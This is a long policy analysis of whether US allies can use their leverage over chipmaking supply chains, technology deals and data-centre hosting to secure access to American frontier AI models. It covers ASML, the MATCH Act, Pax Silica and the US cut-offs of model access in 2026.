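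Even if Ikenberry is right about 1945, his theory may not apply to AI. The United States expected other countries to recover after the war, so it had reason to settle the rules quickly. Weaker states might have got better terms by waiting, and Ikenberry treats their willingness to sign as a puzzle. The closing-window argument assumes that the leading state's power will grow relative to others. If the leader expects this too, it has reason to wait, and its allies have reason to hurry.

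Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, model a world in which the largest economy decides in each period whether trade runs on rules or on power. The rules are easy to abandon but hard to restore. A dominant country gains at first by abandoning them, yet it may keep them if it expects another country to overtake it and, without rules, use its power freely.

The reasoning is easier to see in a simplified version. Suppose that abandoning the rules earns the leader *g* a year while it leads and costs it *h* a year once another country has permanently overtaken it. Let *p* be the yearly chance of being overtaken and *δ* the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. If later leaders would keep any rules they inherited, the current one should keep them when

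*δph* / (1 − *δ*) > *g*.

If *δ* is 0.9 and *g* equals *h*, the leader keeps the rules when its chance of being overtaken is above about 11 per cent a year. If it thinks the chance is 1 per cent, it keeps them only if *h* is more than 11 times *g*. With a decisive lead, *p* is zero and the leader has no reason of this kind to keep them.

Carvalho and colleagues also find a reason for rules that doesn't depend on decline. Smaller countries may expect a very large economy (a "hegemon" in the model) to exploit them so badly that they refuse to deal with it. The hegemon then does better under rules, because the smaller countries become willing to take part. An AI leader would have the same incentive only while it wanted something from the smaller countries.

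The 1990s provide some evidence that a rising leader will sign new rules. Between 1990 and 1998 the American economy grew by 27 per cent, Europe's by 16 and Japan's by 7, according to Ikenberry's 2003 article. The United States still helped create the WTO and the North American Free Trade Agreement in that decade. But those agreements opened foreign markets to American companies. Limits on how the United States could use superintelligence would require it to give up much more, and it might gain nothing in return.

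### Why it might still sign early

Even if the United States expects its power to grow, it may be unsure of beating China. The Soviet threat helped overcome American doubts about permanent commitments to Europe, and competition with China could similarly make Washington more willing to commit to its allies. This would probably do more to help allies secure access to AI and economic benefits than to help them restrain American development, since Washington could share models with Japan or Britain without slowing down.

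The leader may also need allies to invest. A foreign supplier that builds a factory mainly for American customers risks losing its bargaining power once the factory is built (an "obsolescing bargain"), so it may refuse to build without some protection. The leader can therefore gain more from rules that protect the supplier than from the freedom to exploit it. This incentive lasts only as long as the leader needs new capacity that it can't build at home or obtain by threats.

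Fear of a hostile coalition gives the leading state a weaker reason to sign. Realists such as Kenneth Waltz expect states to join forces against the strongest one, and Ikenberry argues that restraint reduces their wish to do so. Yet in 2001 Ikenberry found little sign of such a coalition, even though the United States was by far the strongest state. American leaders may conclude either that their restraint worked or that they never needed it. The threat should matter most before the lead becomes decisive, because afterwards a coalition might be unable to change the outcome.

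An expected change of government could make leaders more willing to bind their country. A president who expects to lose the next election resembles Ikenberry's declining leading state, even if the country's power is growing. That president might sign an agreement with allies partly to restrict what a successor could do with advanced AI.

But the next president may withdraw from an agreement. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice in less than ten years, and each reversal followed a change of president. Congress can make withdrawal harder, as it did in December 2023 when it barred presidents from withdrawing the country from NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new law.

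If Jervis is right about constituencies, AI agreements would be hardest to cancel when American companies profit from them. If American developers earned large sums from selling allied countries guaranteed access to their AI, they would lobby to keep the arrangement. Few American companies would have a similar stake in a promise not to coerce those countries.

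## Allied control of the chip supply chain

American companies design the chips behind most frontier models, but they can't make the best chips without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Japanese materials. If the leader needs its allies now, as premise 1 of the closing-window argument claims, that need should be visible in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is the obvious test because ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials for *Challenges to Chokepoints* and concluded that ASML alone had given the Dutch government little leverage in talks with Washington.

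### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, using specialised software that also comes mostly from American firms. It sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest foundry company, according to Chatham House.

The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens in light, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. The foundry then washes off the soft parts, etches the pattern into the material underneath and starts on the next layer. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly.

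Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and can make chips up to the "7-nanometre" generation. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and chipmakers need them for the 5-nanometre generation and beyond. Dylan puts ASML's share of the EUV market at 100 per cent.

| What an AI chip needs | Main allied suppliers | Who else makes it |
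|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Nobody |
| DUV immersion machines | ASML | Nikon (Japan) |
| Etching and deposition machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Chinese firms |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | Smaller makers, some of them American |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron (US) |
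| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) |

Lithography is the only field on this list in which no American company competes. If South Korea withheld its memory chips, the US government could give Micron, which already makes them, money and priority access to materials. Micron still couldn't quickly replace its two larger South Korean rivals.

An American copy of ASML would be hard to build. Developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography cost tens of billions of dollars. In the machine's light source, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. One German company, Zeiss, makes all the mirrors. Some of the maintenance depends on skills engineers learn only on the job. Canon has spent years on an alternative that stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly.

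### What would happen if supply stopped

A Dutch embargo on new EUV machines would hardly affect this year's chip output. Foundries would keep using the machines they already had and would lose only their planned growth. Suppose their capacity is 100 units and grows by 20 a year, and each new machine takes six months to start producing. If deliveries stopped today, capacity would still rise to 110 over the next six months as recently delivered machines came into use. After 18 months it would be 110 instead of 130, a shortfall of about 15 per cent.

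Cutting off repairs and spare parts would hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites some experts' estimate that without this service, all the advanced machines in Chinese factories would be inoperable within a year.

ChinaTalk expects a slower decline. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese and could keep doing the work for another employer. Parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography. An embargo against foundries in Taiwan or Arizona would have the same effects, except that the American government could try to maintain the supply of EUV light sources, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego.

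Memory and photoresist would run out fastest, because factories use them up with every batch. If chipmakers held two months' stock of high-bandwidth memory, a complete embargo would stop them from finishing AI chips from the third month onward. South Korea could therefore do damage more quickly than the Netherlands, although its memory is easier to replace than Dutch lithography machines.

An embargo would not disable the chips already in American data centres, so the United States could keep training models on them. If the Dutch government waited until a decisive lead was months away, withholding lithography machines would come too late to matter. To slow the United States in time, the Netherlands would have to act a year or two earlier, when the danger would be much harder to prove to Dutch voters.

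The Dutch company ASML sells most of its EUV machines to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips and memory for American companies. To deprive the United States of AI chips, the Dutch government would have to cut off the two countries it most needed as partners.

### American leverage over the same machines

EUV began partly as an American project. When Congress cut government funding for the research in 1996, the chipmaker Intel organised a consortium to continue it. ASML was allowed to join, while tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon. In 2001 ASML bought the leading American lithography company, and it still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. It also relies on light sources from San Diego, inspection tools from San Jose and a large research centre in Connecticut.

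Two American rules give Washington legal control through these links. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the Commerce Department can require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology or software. The *de minimis rule* covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American content. Washington has set that share at zero for some lithography machines, so the rule covers any of them with an American part.

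These rules let the United States block ASML's sales but not compel them. If the Dutch stopped supplying the foundries that serve American companies, Washington could retaliate by withholding light sources, but then ASML couldn't make EUV machines for anyone and the shortage would get worse. Washington would do better to retaliate in other areas. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States could impose tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence or weaken its support for European security, including over Ukraine. No clever AI policy, Leicht said, would protect allies from this.

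Dylan sets three conditions for real leverage. The leader must be unable to replace the ally's product easily, it must lose more from a cut-off than the ally does, and the ally must be able to withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts. ASML clearly meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because an embargo would damage many American companies but could ruin ASML. The Netherlands on its own almost certainly fails the third.

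### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. The following month the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington couldn't simply impose its wishes "because the Americans need us too." By the end of January 2023 the Dutch and American governments had made an unpublished deal. Japan announced in March that 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment would need export licences from July, and in June the Dutch government introduced export licences for ASML's most advanced DUV immersion machines.

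Dylan's interviewees generally agreed that the Dutch wouldn't have acted when they did without American pressure. The Netherlands seemed to get something in return. The United States had restricted its own companies first, and a senior Commerce Department official called this a "down payment" on what it would do. ASML also kept shipping to China for months after the deal, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

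Both gains look smaller on inspection. The US government wanted the controls on its own companies anyway, because it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay didn't show Dutch resistance. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch government revoked some licences in January 2024. The US government had meanwhile claimed authority over some older ASML machines. The Dutch adopted the same limits in September 2024, which put those exports back under Dutch law but left the restrictions in place.

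The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Officials held back mainly because the Biden administration valued voluntary cooperation with allies, and partly because they feared that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

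The Netherlands therefore yielded on the main point. Former American officials may have reasons to play down an ally's influence, but the revoked licences support their account. The case doesn't show how Washington would respond to a serious threat, because the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American suppliers and weren't asking for access to AI. It is better evidence that the Dutch were unwilling to use their leverage than that using it would have failed.

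### The MATCH Act of 2026

The Trump administration left these controls largely unchanged, and some members of Congress grew impatient. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) reported on 2 April that members of both parties had introduced a bill aimed at companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would ban the sale of the most essential equipment, including DUV immersion machines, anywhere in a "country of concern" such as China, according to the office of Senator Kim, one of its sponsors.

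Under the bill, allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies. An early version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), directed officials to start talks with allied governments immediately but also specified what the talks should achieve.

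China provided 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML's finance chief argued in October that the restrictions would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines sooner.

The Dutch government openly opposed the bill. By June its ministers had made two trips to Washington in a short period to discuss it, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister as mainly irritated after the second. In November the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to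 Congress, while Prime Minister Rob Jetten looked for support in Europe, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Congress narrowed the bill, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, but the new version would still ban sales to three Chinese chipmakers for factories that can't buy American tools. Foreign companies would need American licences to service machines in those factories, though officials would no longer have to refuse the licences. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December.

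ASML may keep some of its service business in China, but only with American permission. The Dutch objected above all to Washington making that decision, and they have won no concession on this point. Allies are also wary of controls that come as "a US legislative mandate rather than a negotiated arrangement", according to two analysts quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Allies have defeated this kind of measure before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to continue the work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, doubts that it will be repeated. European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the profits of particular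 companies. Allies have also put up with worse, including American threats to annex Greenland. But the pipeline dispute shows that the American government can back down when several governments together defy it over something they care about.

### Moving production to the United States

TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona factory in late 2024, making 4-nanometre chips when its factories in Taiwan were already making more advanced 3-nanometre ones. In March 2025 it raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. The expansion will take until at least the end of the decade. Once it is complete, TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, so most of that capacity would still be in Taiwan.

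Governments have promised much larger sums. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and offered another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Japan pledged $550 billion in 2025 and South Korea $350 billion, both in exchange for lower tariffs, but much of that money is for shipbuilding, energy and other industries. These totals are a poor guide to when factories will produce chips. For memory, a better guide is SK Hynix's schedule, which plans for high-bandwidth memory packaging to start in Indiana in 2028.

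Each new chip factory in the United States reduces Taiwan's or South Korea's leverage but not the Netherlands', because a foundry in Arizona needs the same EUV machines as one in Taiwan. These factories may even make a Dutch threat easier to target, since the Netherlands could refuse to service machines in the United States without harming Taiwan. But the United States would have the machines, many of the engineers and the San Diego light-source factory within its borders.

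The American start-up Substrate wants to end dependence on ASML. It raised $100 million in 2025 to develop X-ray lithography and aims to produce chips in 2028. But ASML's technology took more than 20 years to get from the company's first investments to mass production. Even at four times that speed, Substrate would need over five years, unless much better AI speeds up the engineering. Another American start-up, xLight, is building a new light source, for which the Commerce Department offered up to $150 million in December 2025. The light source is meant to work with ASML's machines, so it would strengthen American influence over ASML rather than replace the company.

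A country can also lose its leverage by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, cites this as a case of trade coercion breaking up a regional supply chain. A Dutch embargo on EUV machines would similarly persuade Washington to spend almost any amount on a domestic alternative. The Netherlands could probably use its monopoly to full effect only once, though an alternative to the machines would take far longer to build than a new source of chemicals.

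### The threat to sell to China

Davidson's plan for Forethought ultimately relies on the threat to supply China instead of the United States. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today, but thinks that could change as governments come to understand what advanced AI means for their security. The threat would also have to be believable, because Washington won't make concessions to prevent something it doesn't expect to happen.

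A threat to sell EUV machines to China would be hard to make believable. ASML has never shipped one there, and the Dutch government would have to reverse a policy it has followed since 2019. Delivery would also require American cooperation, because the machines cannot work without a light source from San Diego. American export law was designed to block this kind of sale, so the threat is weaker than a threat to stop supplying American partners, even though it sounds more drastic.

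Even a successful sale might leave the ally worse off. China would have strong reasons to copy the machines, and once it had enough of them it could go back on any promise to share its best AI. The ally would still be relying on a promise it couldn't enforce. Taiwan also can't plausibly threaten to strengthen a government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for protection against China and North Korea.

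The United States would probably retaliate before the first machine arrived. In 2023, a surge in legal sales of older machines was enough to make American officials approach the Dutch government, and several of those officials later wished they had been tougher. An open threat would give Congress a strong argument for laws much harsher than the MATCH Act.

The threat becomes more credible as relations get worse. An ally that had already lost American models and protection would have less to fear from retaliation, and might turn to China because it had nowhere else to go. But by then it would be too late for the ally to use the threat to get a good deal.

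Allies have a milder way to use the Chinese market as leverage, which doesn't require arming China. Washington wants them to stop selling and servicing certain machines there, and they could ask for something in return for cooperating on these export controls, such as guaranteed access to frontier models. The Netherlands doesn't appear to have asked for this in 2023, and the MATCH Act would make it much harder to ask later, because the United States would impose the restrictions whether or not the Dutch agreed. The window for this kind of bargain may therefore be closing because of US legislation, even without a decisive lead in AI.

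### Could joint pressure secure chips?

Leicht thinks that allies could use their position in the supply chain to get chips, provided they act together. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht suggests that they first offer to keep expanding their output of machines, memory and other inputs and to supply them only to the American side. In return, they could buy some of the finished chips for their own use. If Washington refused, they could limit supply and, in the extreme case, threaten to sell some of these inputs to China.

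Leicht discusses how allies could equip their own frontier AI project, which might need about three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips. The United States would prefer to keep every chip, but would be better off sharing some than losing the supply. Nvidia might side with the allies, since it likes having many customers and would suffer from a shortage of parts. The allies would need their leverage only until the chips were installed, and Washington might not resist very hard early on if it expected the project to fail.

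guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, accepts that ASML alone gave the Dutch almost no leverage, but argues that middle powers have never seriously tried pooling what they control. A coalition would come closer to meeting Dylan's conditions. South Korean memory would make an embargo hurt within months, while Dutch machines would make it hard to escape over the following years. Micron might partly make up for lost South Korean memory, but it would need Japanese materials and Dutch machines to expand. The members could also share the cost of American retaliation, though Washington would surely try to buy off or punish them one at a time.

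None of this has been tested, and the Dutch record is a reason to doubt that even a coalition would succeed. But the allies would be asking for much less than the Dutch were. Blocking the MATCH Act would leave open what Congress sees as a gap in US defences against China, while selling allies a share of the chips would leave the United States with somewhat less computing power but bring in revenue. The same leverage would probably not win a pause in AI development, which is a far bigger request.

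## Technology deals signed or offered since 2025

Allies have mostly dealt with Washington on AI by signing technology agreements rather than threatening to withhold supplies. Since September 2025 the United States has concluded Technology Prosperity Deals with the UK, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. It has also built Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. The British, Japanese and Swedish deals do not guarantee access to frontier models. An ally might do better to seek a guarantee from an American developer in exchange for electricity and land, but the developer would still have to obey the US government.

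### What the Technology Prosperity Deals contain

President Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed the British deal on 18 September 2025. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described the United States as "exporting its world-class tech stack", meaning the whole set of products from chips and data centres to models.

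The White House published the full text of the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government. In the AI section, the two countries "intend" to build infrastructure together, help researchers get computing power and promote exports of both countries' AI. They set no dates or amounts for these plans, but for nuclear energy they set targets of two years to review a reactor design, one year to license a site and full independence from Russian fuel by the end of 2028.

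The most useful AI provision for Britain may be the partnership between the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart in testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They plan to study what the most advanced models can do and to exchange staff. If the partnership ended, British staff would keep what they had learned, as British physicists did after Los Alamos. But testing models would teach them much less about building one than Los Alamos taught the physicists about building a bomb.

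Japan signed its deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the two governments plan to ensure "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" and to strengthen those that cover critical technologies. Such measures would normally include export controls. Japan's cooperation on chipmaking equipment is one of the few things it could trade for model access, but the memorandum contains no such trade.

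South Korea concluded its deal in the same week. It agreed with the United States to develop an "innovation-friendly" AI policy framework and to cooperate on exporting the full range of AI technology, according to Asia Business Daily (2025). McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that neither Asian deal was legally binding.

Sweden followed in May 2026 with the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026) and the Swedish government. The British, Japanese and Swedish texts all state that they create no legal obligations and commit nobody to spend money. They differ mainly in how they take effect:

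| Partner | When the deal takes effect | How either side can leave | Guaranteed access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal | Written notice, 180 days ahead unless both agree another date | None |
| Japan | When both sides have signed | Written notice, 180 days ahead unless both agree another date | None |
| Sweden | On the last signature | Written notice, 180 days ahead | None |

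The Swedish memorandum also "does not authorize any transfer of classified, controlled, or proprietary information". A frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are proprietary, so Sweden would need a separate contract to run a copy of the model on its own machines.

### How the British deal stalled

In December 2025, less than three months after the signing, the United States halted work on the British deal because of disputes over other areas of trade. Leicht cites food safety standards as an example of an issue that can hold up a technology deal, and says the Trump administration usually negotiates by bundling technology with other trade issues.

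The memorandum was to take effect only alongside progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the wider trade agreement between the two countries. The United States could therefore stop it by finding that progress too slow, without withdrawing or giving 180 days' notice. The memorandum's few deadlines depended on the same condition. Ministers, for example, were to set up a working group within six months of the date it took effect.

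This failure doesn't fit the bargaining model of promises under shifting power, because American power over Britain had hardly changed since September. The United States had found that Britain wanted the deal and could be pressed for concessions on other issues in return. An ally that signs early to secure its position in AI may give the leader one more thing to withhold in talks about food or taxes. The ally can also link separate issues, but the smaller country usually has fewer on which it can risk a dispute.

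Britain gave up little in the deal that it couldn't take back. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considered the deal perhaps the closest example of the layered access that middle powers need, and regretted that it had stalled. It is unclear whether the two governments have since resumed work on it. Britain remains in other American initiatives, including Pax Silica, which it joined at its launch, the same month the deal stalled.

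### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. The members want to depend less on vulnerable suppliers of minerals, chips and energy. The text, available from the Government of Lithuania as *Pax Silica Declaration*, opens with shared aims such as prosperity and economic security.

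Much of Pax Silica's growth came at a summit in Washington in June 2026. The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the declaration for the European Union (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also joined, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Dutch ministers were trying at the time to stop the MATCH Act. Joining the coalition evidently did little to help them, since congressional leaders went ahead with the bill.

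At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF says the statement is partly about expanding access to AI. Yet that month the Commerce Department had made Anthropic disable its newest models for all foreign nationals. Asked about this for The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), a State Department representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". Washington evidently did not think that what its partners had signed promised them uninterrupted access.

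On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the UK. The signatories did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, which supply the chips and machines that the United States would find hardest to replace. The Financial Times reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

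The declaration covers two kinds of asset. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give an adversary a military or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories proposed five working groups, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists from the State Department's release:

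1. policies that favour innovation
2. the use of AI in important parts of the economy
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
5. the security and resilience of AI

The signatories call for stronger enforcement of protective measures, but each government would enforce its own. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation, without automatic trade bans or treaty-like duties. The signatories have no common list of controlled technologies, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Even so, some EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

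The signatories stressed the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", a phrase that doesn't specify any model, date or quantity. The definition of sensitive technologies also seems broad enough to include frontier models, so an American official could cite the declaration to justify restricting a model as easily as sharing it. A country can't plan to use AI throughout its economy without knowing which models it will get, so an ally that wanted a firmer commitment could raise access in the second working group.

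Pax Silica has also brought its members little money. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. By comparison, five American companies were expected to invest $700 billion in 2026, or about $250 million every three hours. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, which could speed up customs checks for approved shippers. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written before the coalition's first anniversary, found no clear partnerships with private investors and urged the members to announce some by December 2026.

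### How compute-for-access would work

Governments can also seek access from the companies that make the models. Leicht's compute-for-access bargain would do this in five steps:

1. The host country offers land, fast permits and electricity, perhaps at a subsidised price.
2. In return, the developer signs a contract to keep supplying its best models, ideally with access parity.
3. The developer or its cloud partner builds the data centre and fills it with chips. It now has a lot of money tied up in the host country.
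4. If the developer breaks its promise, the host can stop supplying the power.
5. If Washington tries to restrict access, the developer has a reason to lobby against the restriction, because its investment is at risk.

Steps 3 and 4 use Vernon's obsolescing bargain to the host's advantage. Step 5 is meant to solve a different problem by giving an American company a stake in keeping an ally connected.

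To meet Leicht's benchmark, the host has to deliver about a gigawatt within 18 to 24 months. The site must also be secure. Leicht notes that developers hesitate to put their model weights in poorly protected data centres, where a foreign government could steal them, and that many countries haven't begun to secure theirs. A host can therefore offer better protection along with electricity, which would weaken one of Washington's arguments for keeping the models in the United States.

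The contract would also have to define parity carefully. Leicht expects developers to release future models in stages, first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies, most of them American, and then to customers who have passed strict checks. Ordinary users might wait months. A promise to treat an ally's citizens like ordinary Americans would not help a British bank much if American banks already had the model. The contract should compare similar users, so that the British bank gets the model when American banks do. It should also reserve a fixed amount of computing power, because a country could receive a model on the first day but be allowed to use very little of it.

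### What the data-centre projects secured

OpenAI announced several foreign data-centre projects in 2025 under the name Stargate. Three of them show how far allies and partners had got.

The largest deal was in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 was to build a one-gigawatt data centre, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI said it would make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE, which also agreed to invest in American data centres. The UAE was the only one of the three hosts to plan a project of the size Leicht recommends. The builders still needed American export licences for the chips, so the US government could stop the project before the UAE had a working centre it could shut down.

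Stargate Norway was to start with 230 megawatts near Narvik. Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, and Nscale, a British data-centre company, would own it, and OpenAI would be a customer. Norwegian start-ups and researchers were to get priority access to the computing power. Stargate UK was smaller, with 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and possibly 31,000 later. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 31,000 chips would need only about 60 megawatts. Stargate UK was meant to let OpenAI's models run inside Britain for uses where the location of the data matters, such as public services.

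These benefits are real, but none of them is access parity. A Norwegian laboratory with priority on local chips can still be refused the newest model. Leicht describes most Stargate projects as limited in scope and not designed to supply an entire economy. No known deal up to December 2026 guarantees access to frontier models.

Leicht's mechanism depends on the developer losing its investment if the host cuts the power, but the developer may not own the data centre. In Norway, most of that loss would have fallen on Aker and Nscale, while OpenAI, as a customer, would have lost only what it had already committed to pay. A tenant can also leave, and its promise of model access would then be worth nothing. Stargate Norway went ahead without OpenAI. A host that wants the threat of a power cut to work should insist that the developer put in much of the money itself or pay a large deposit.

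### If Washington orders a cut-off

Leicht sees three risks for a country that imports AI. The supplier may keep raising prices, reduce the supply when computing power is scarce, or cut the country off. Competition among suppliers is the best protection against high prices. Compute-for-access is most useful against reduced supply, because a developer with reserved capacity on the host's soil can't easily claim a shortage. It is much weaker against a complete cut-off, especially one that the US government orders.

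If the Commerce Department forbids an American developer to serve foreigners, the developer will almost certainly obey, as Anthropic did in June 2026, even if it has a contract with a foreign host. Who bears the loss then depends on the contract. Developers will want a clause that excuses them when a government order makes it illegal to fulfil the contract. Under that clause, the host must keep supplying cheap power even after it loses the models. If the contract has no such clause, the host can cut off the power, which leaves both sides with a loss.

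A developer that accepts the second kind of contract will want to be paid for the risk. Suppose a one-gigawatt centre costs $40 billion and would lose half its value if the host cut the power. If the developer puts the chance of this at 1 per cent a year, its expected loss is $200 million a year. The centre uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so a discount of about $23 per megawatt-hour would cover the loss. At a 5 per cent chance, the discount would need to be about $114, which is more than many large users pay for electricity. Cheap power can therefore compensate a developer for a small risk of an American order, but probably not for a large one. Leicht accepts that the incentive must match the risk to investors, and is optimistic that the rush for computing power will produce a compromise.

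The host's threat to cut the power may also be hard to believe, because doing so would destroy jobs and tax revenue, and Washington could retaliate in trade or defence. A developer that doubts the threat will ask for a smaller discount, but it will also have less reason to lobby.

Losing the host's customers might not give the developer much reason to lobby either. As long as computing power is scarce, the developer can use chips in Norway or Britain to serve Americans over the internet, so it could lose every Norwegian customer and still keep the centre full. Its motive to lobby therefore comes mainly from the host's power over the centre, and a host removes that motive by promising to supply electricity whatever happens.

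Lobbying also takes time, so it is more likely to succeed against a bill, which companies can fight for months, than against an export order that takes effect at once. Developers have other business with Washington, including government contracts and the approval of new models, and may not want to use up their influence on a foreign customer. Several developers with centres across allied countries would have more influence than one company defending one site.

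Even so, the host can ask for remedies that the developer can still provide. If an order blocked the newest model, the contract could require the developer to keep the previous one running locally, if the order allowed it. If the order covered every model, the contract could give the host the right to run other models on the chips, either ones that anyone can download or those of a company such as Mistral. Neither option would match the frontier models, but the host's hospitals and ministries would keep working. Leicht likewise advises middle powers to keep some secure computing for national security and a developer somewhat behind the frontier as a fallback, because AI can't be stockpiled like oil.

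A host country could get most of these terms from a developer without a treaty or an act of Congress. It has to ask before the developer builds, while the developer still wants the country's electricity and can agree to leave the chips behind.

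## American cut-offs of model access in 2026

The American government interrupted its allies' access to frontier models twice in 2026. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and the company shut them down worldwide for 19 days. In September news broke that the White House had asked developers not to show new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request less than three weeks later. Washington backed down both times, but allied pressure seems to have had little effect in June and may have had more in October.

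### Mythos and the order of 12 June

In April Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and agencies, known as Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Members of the group used it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Anthropic chose who could use the model, and it gave allies very different levels of access. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned something about how the model worked from talks with Anthropic but could not test it, according to The Decoder. Glasswing was at first open only to American participants, which frustrated the foreign diplomats who spoke to Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary (*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026).

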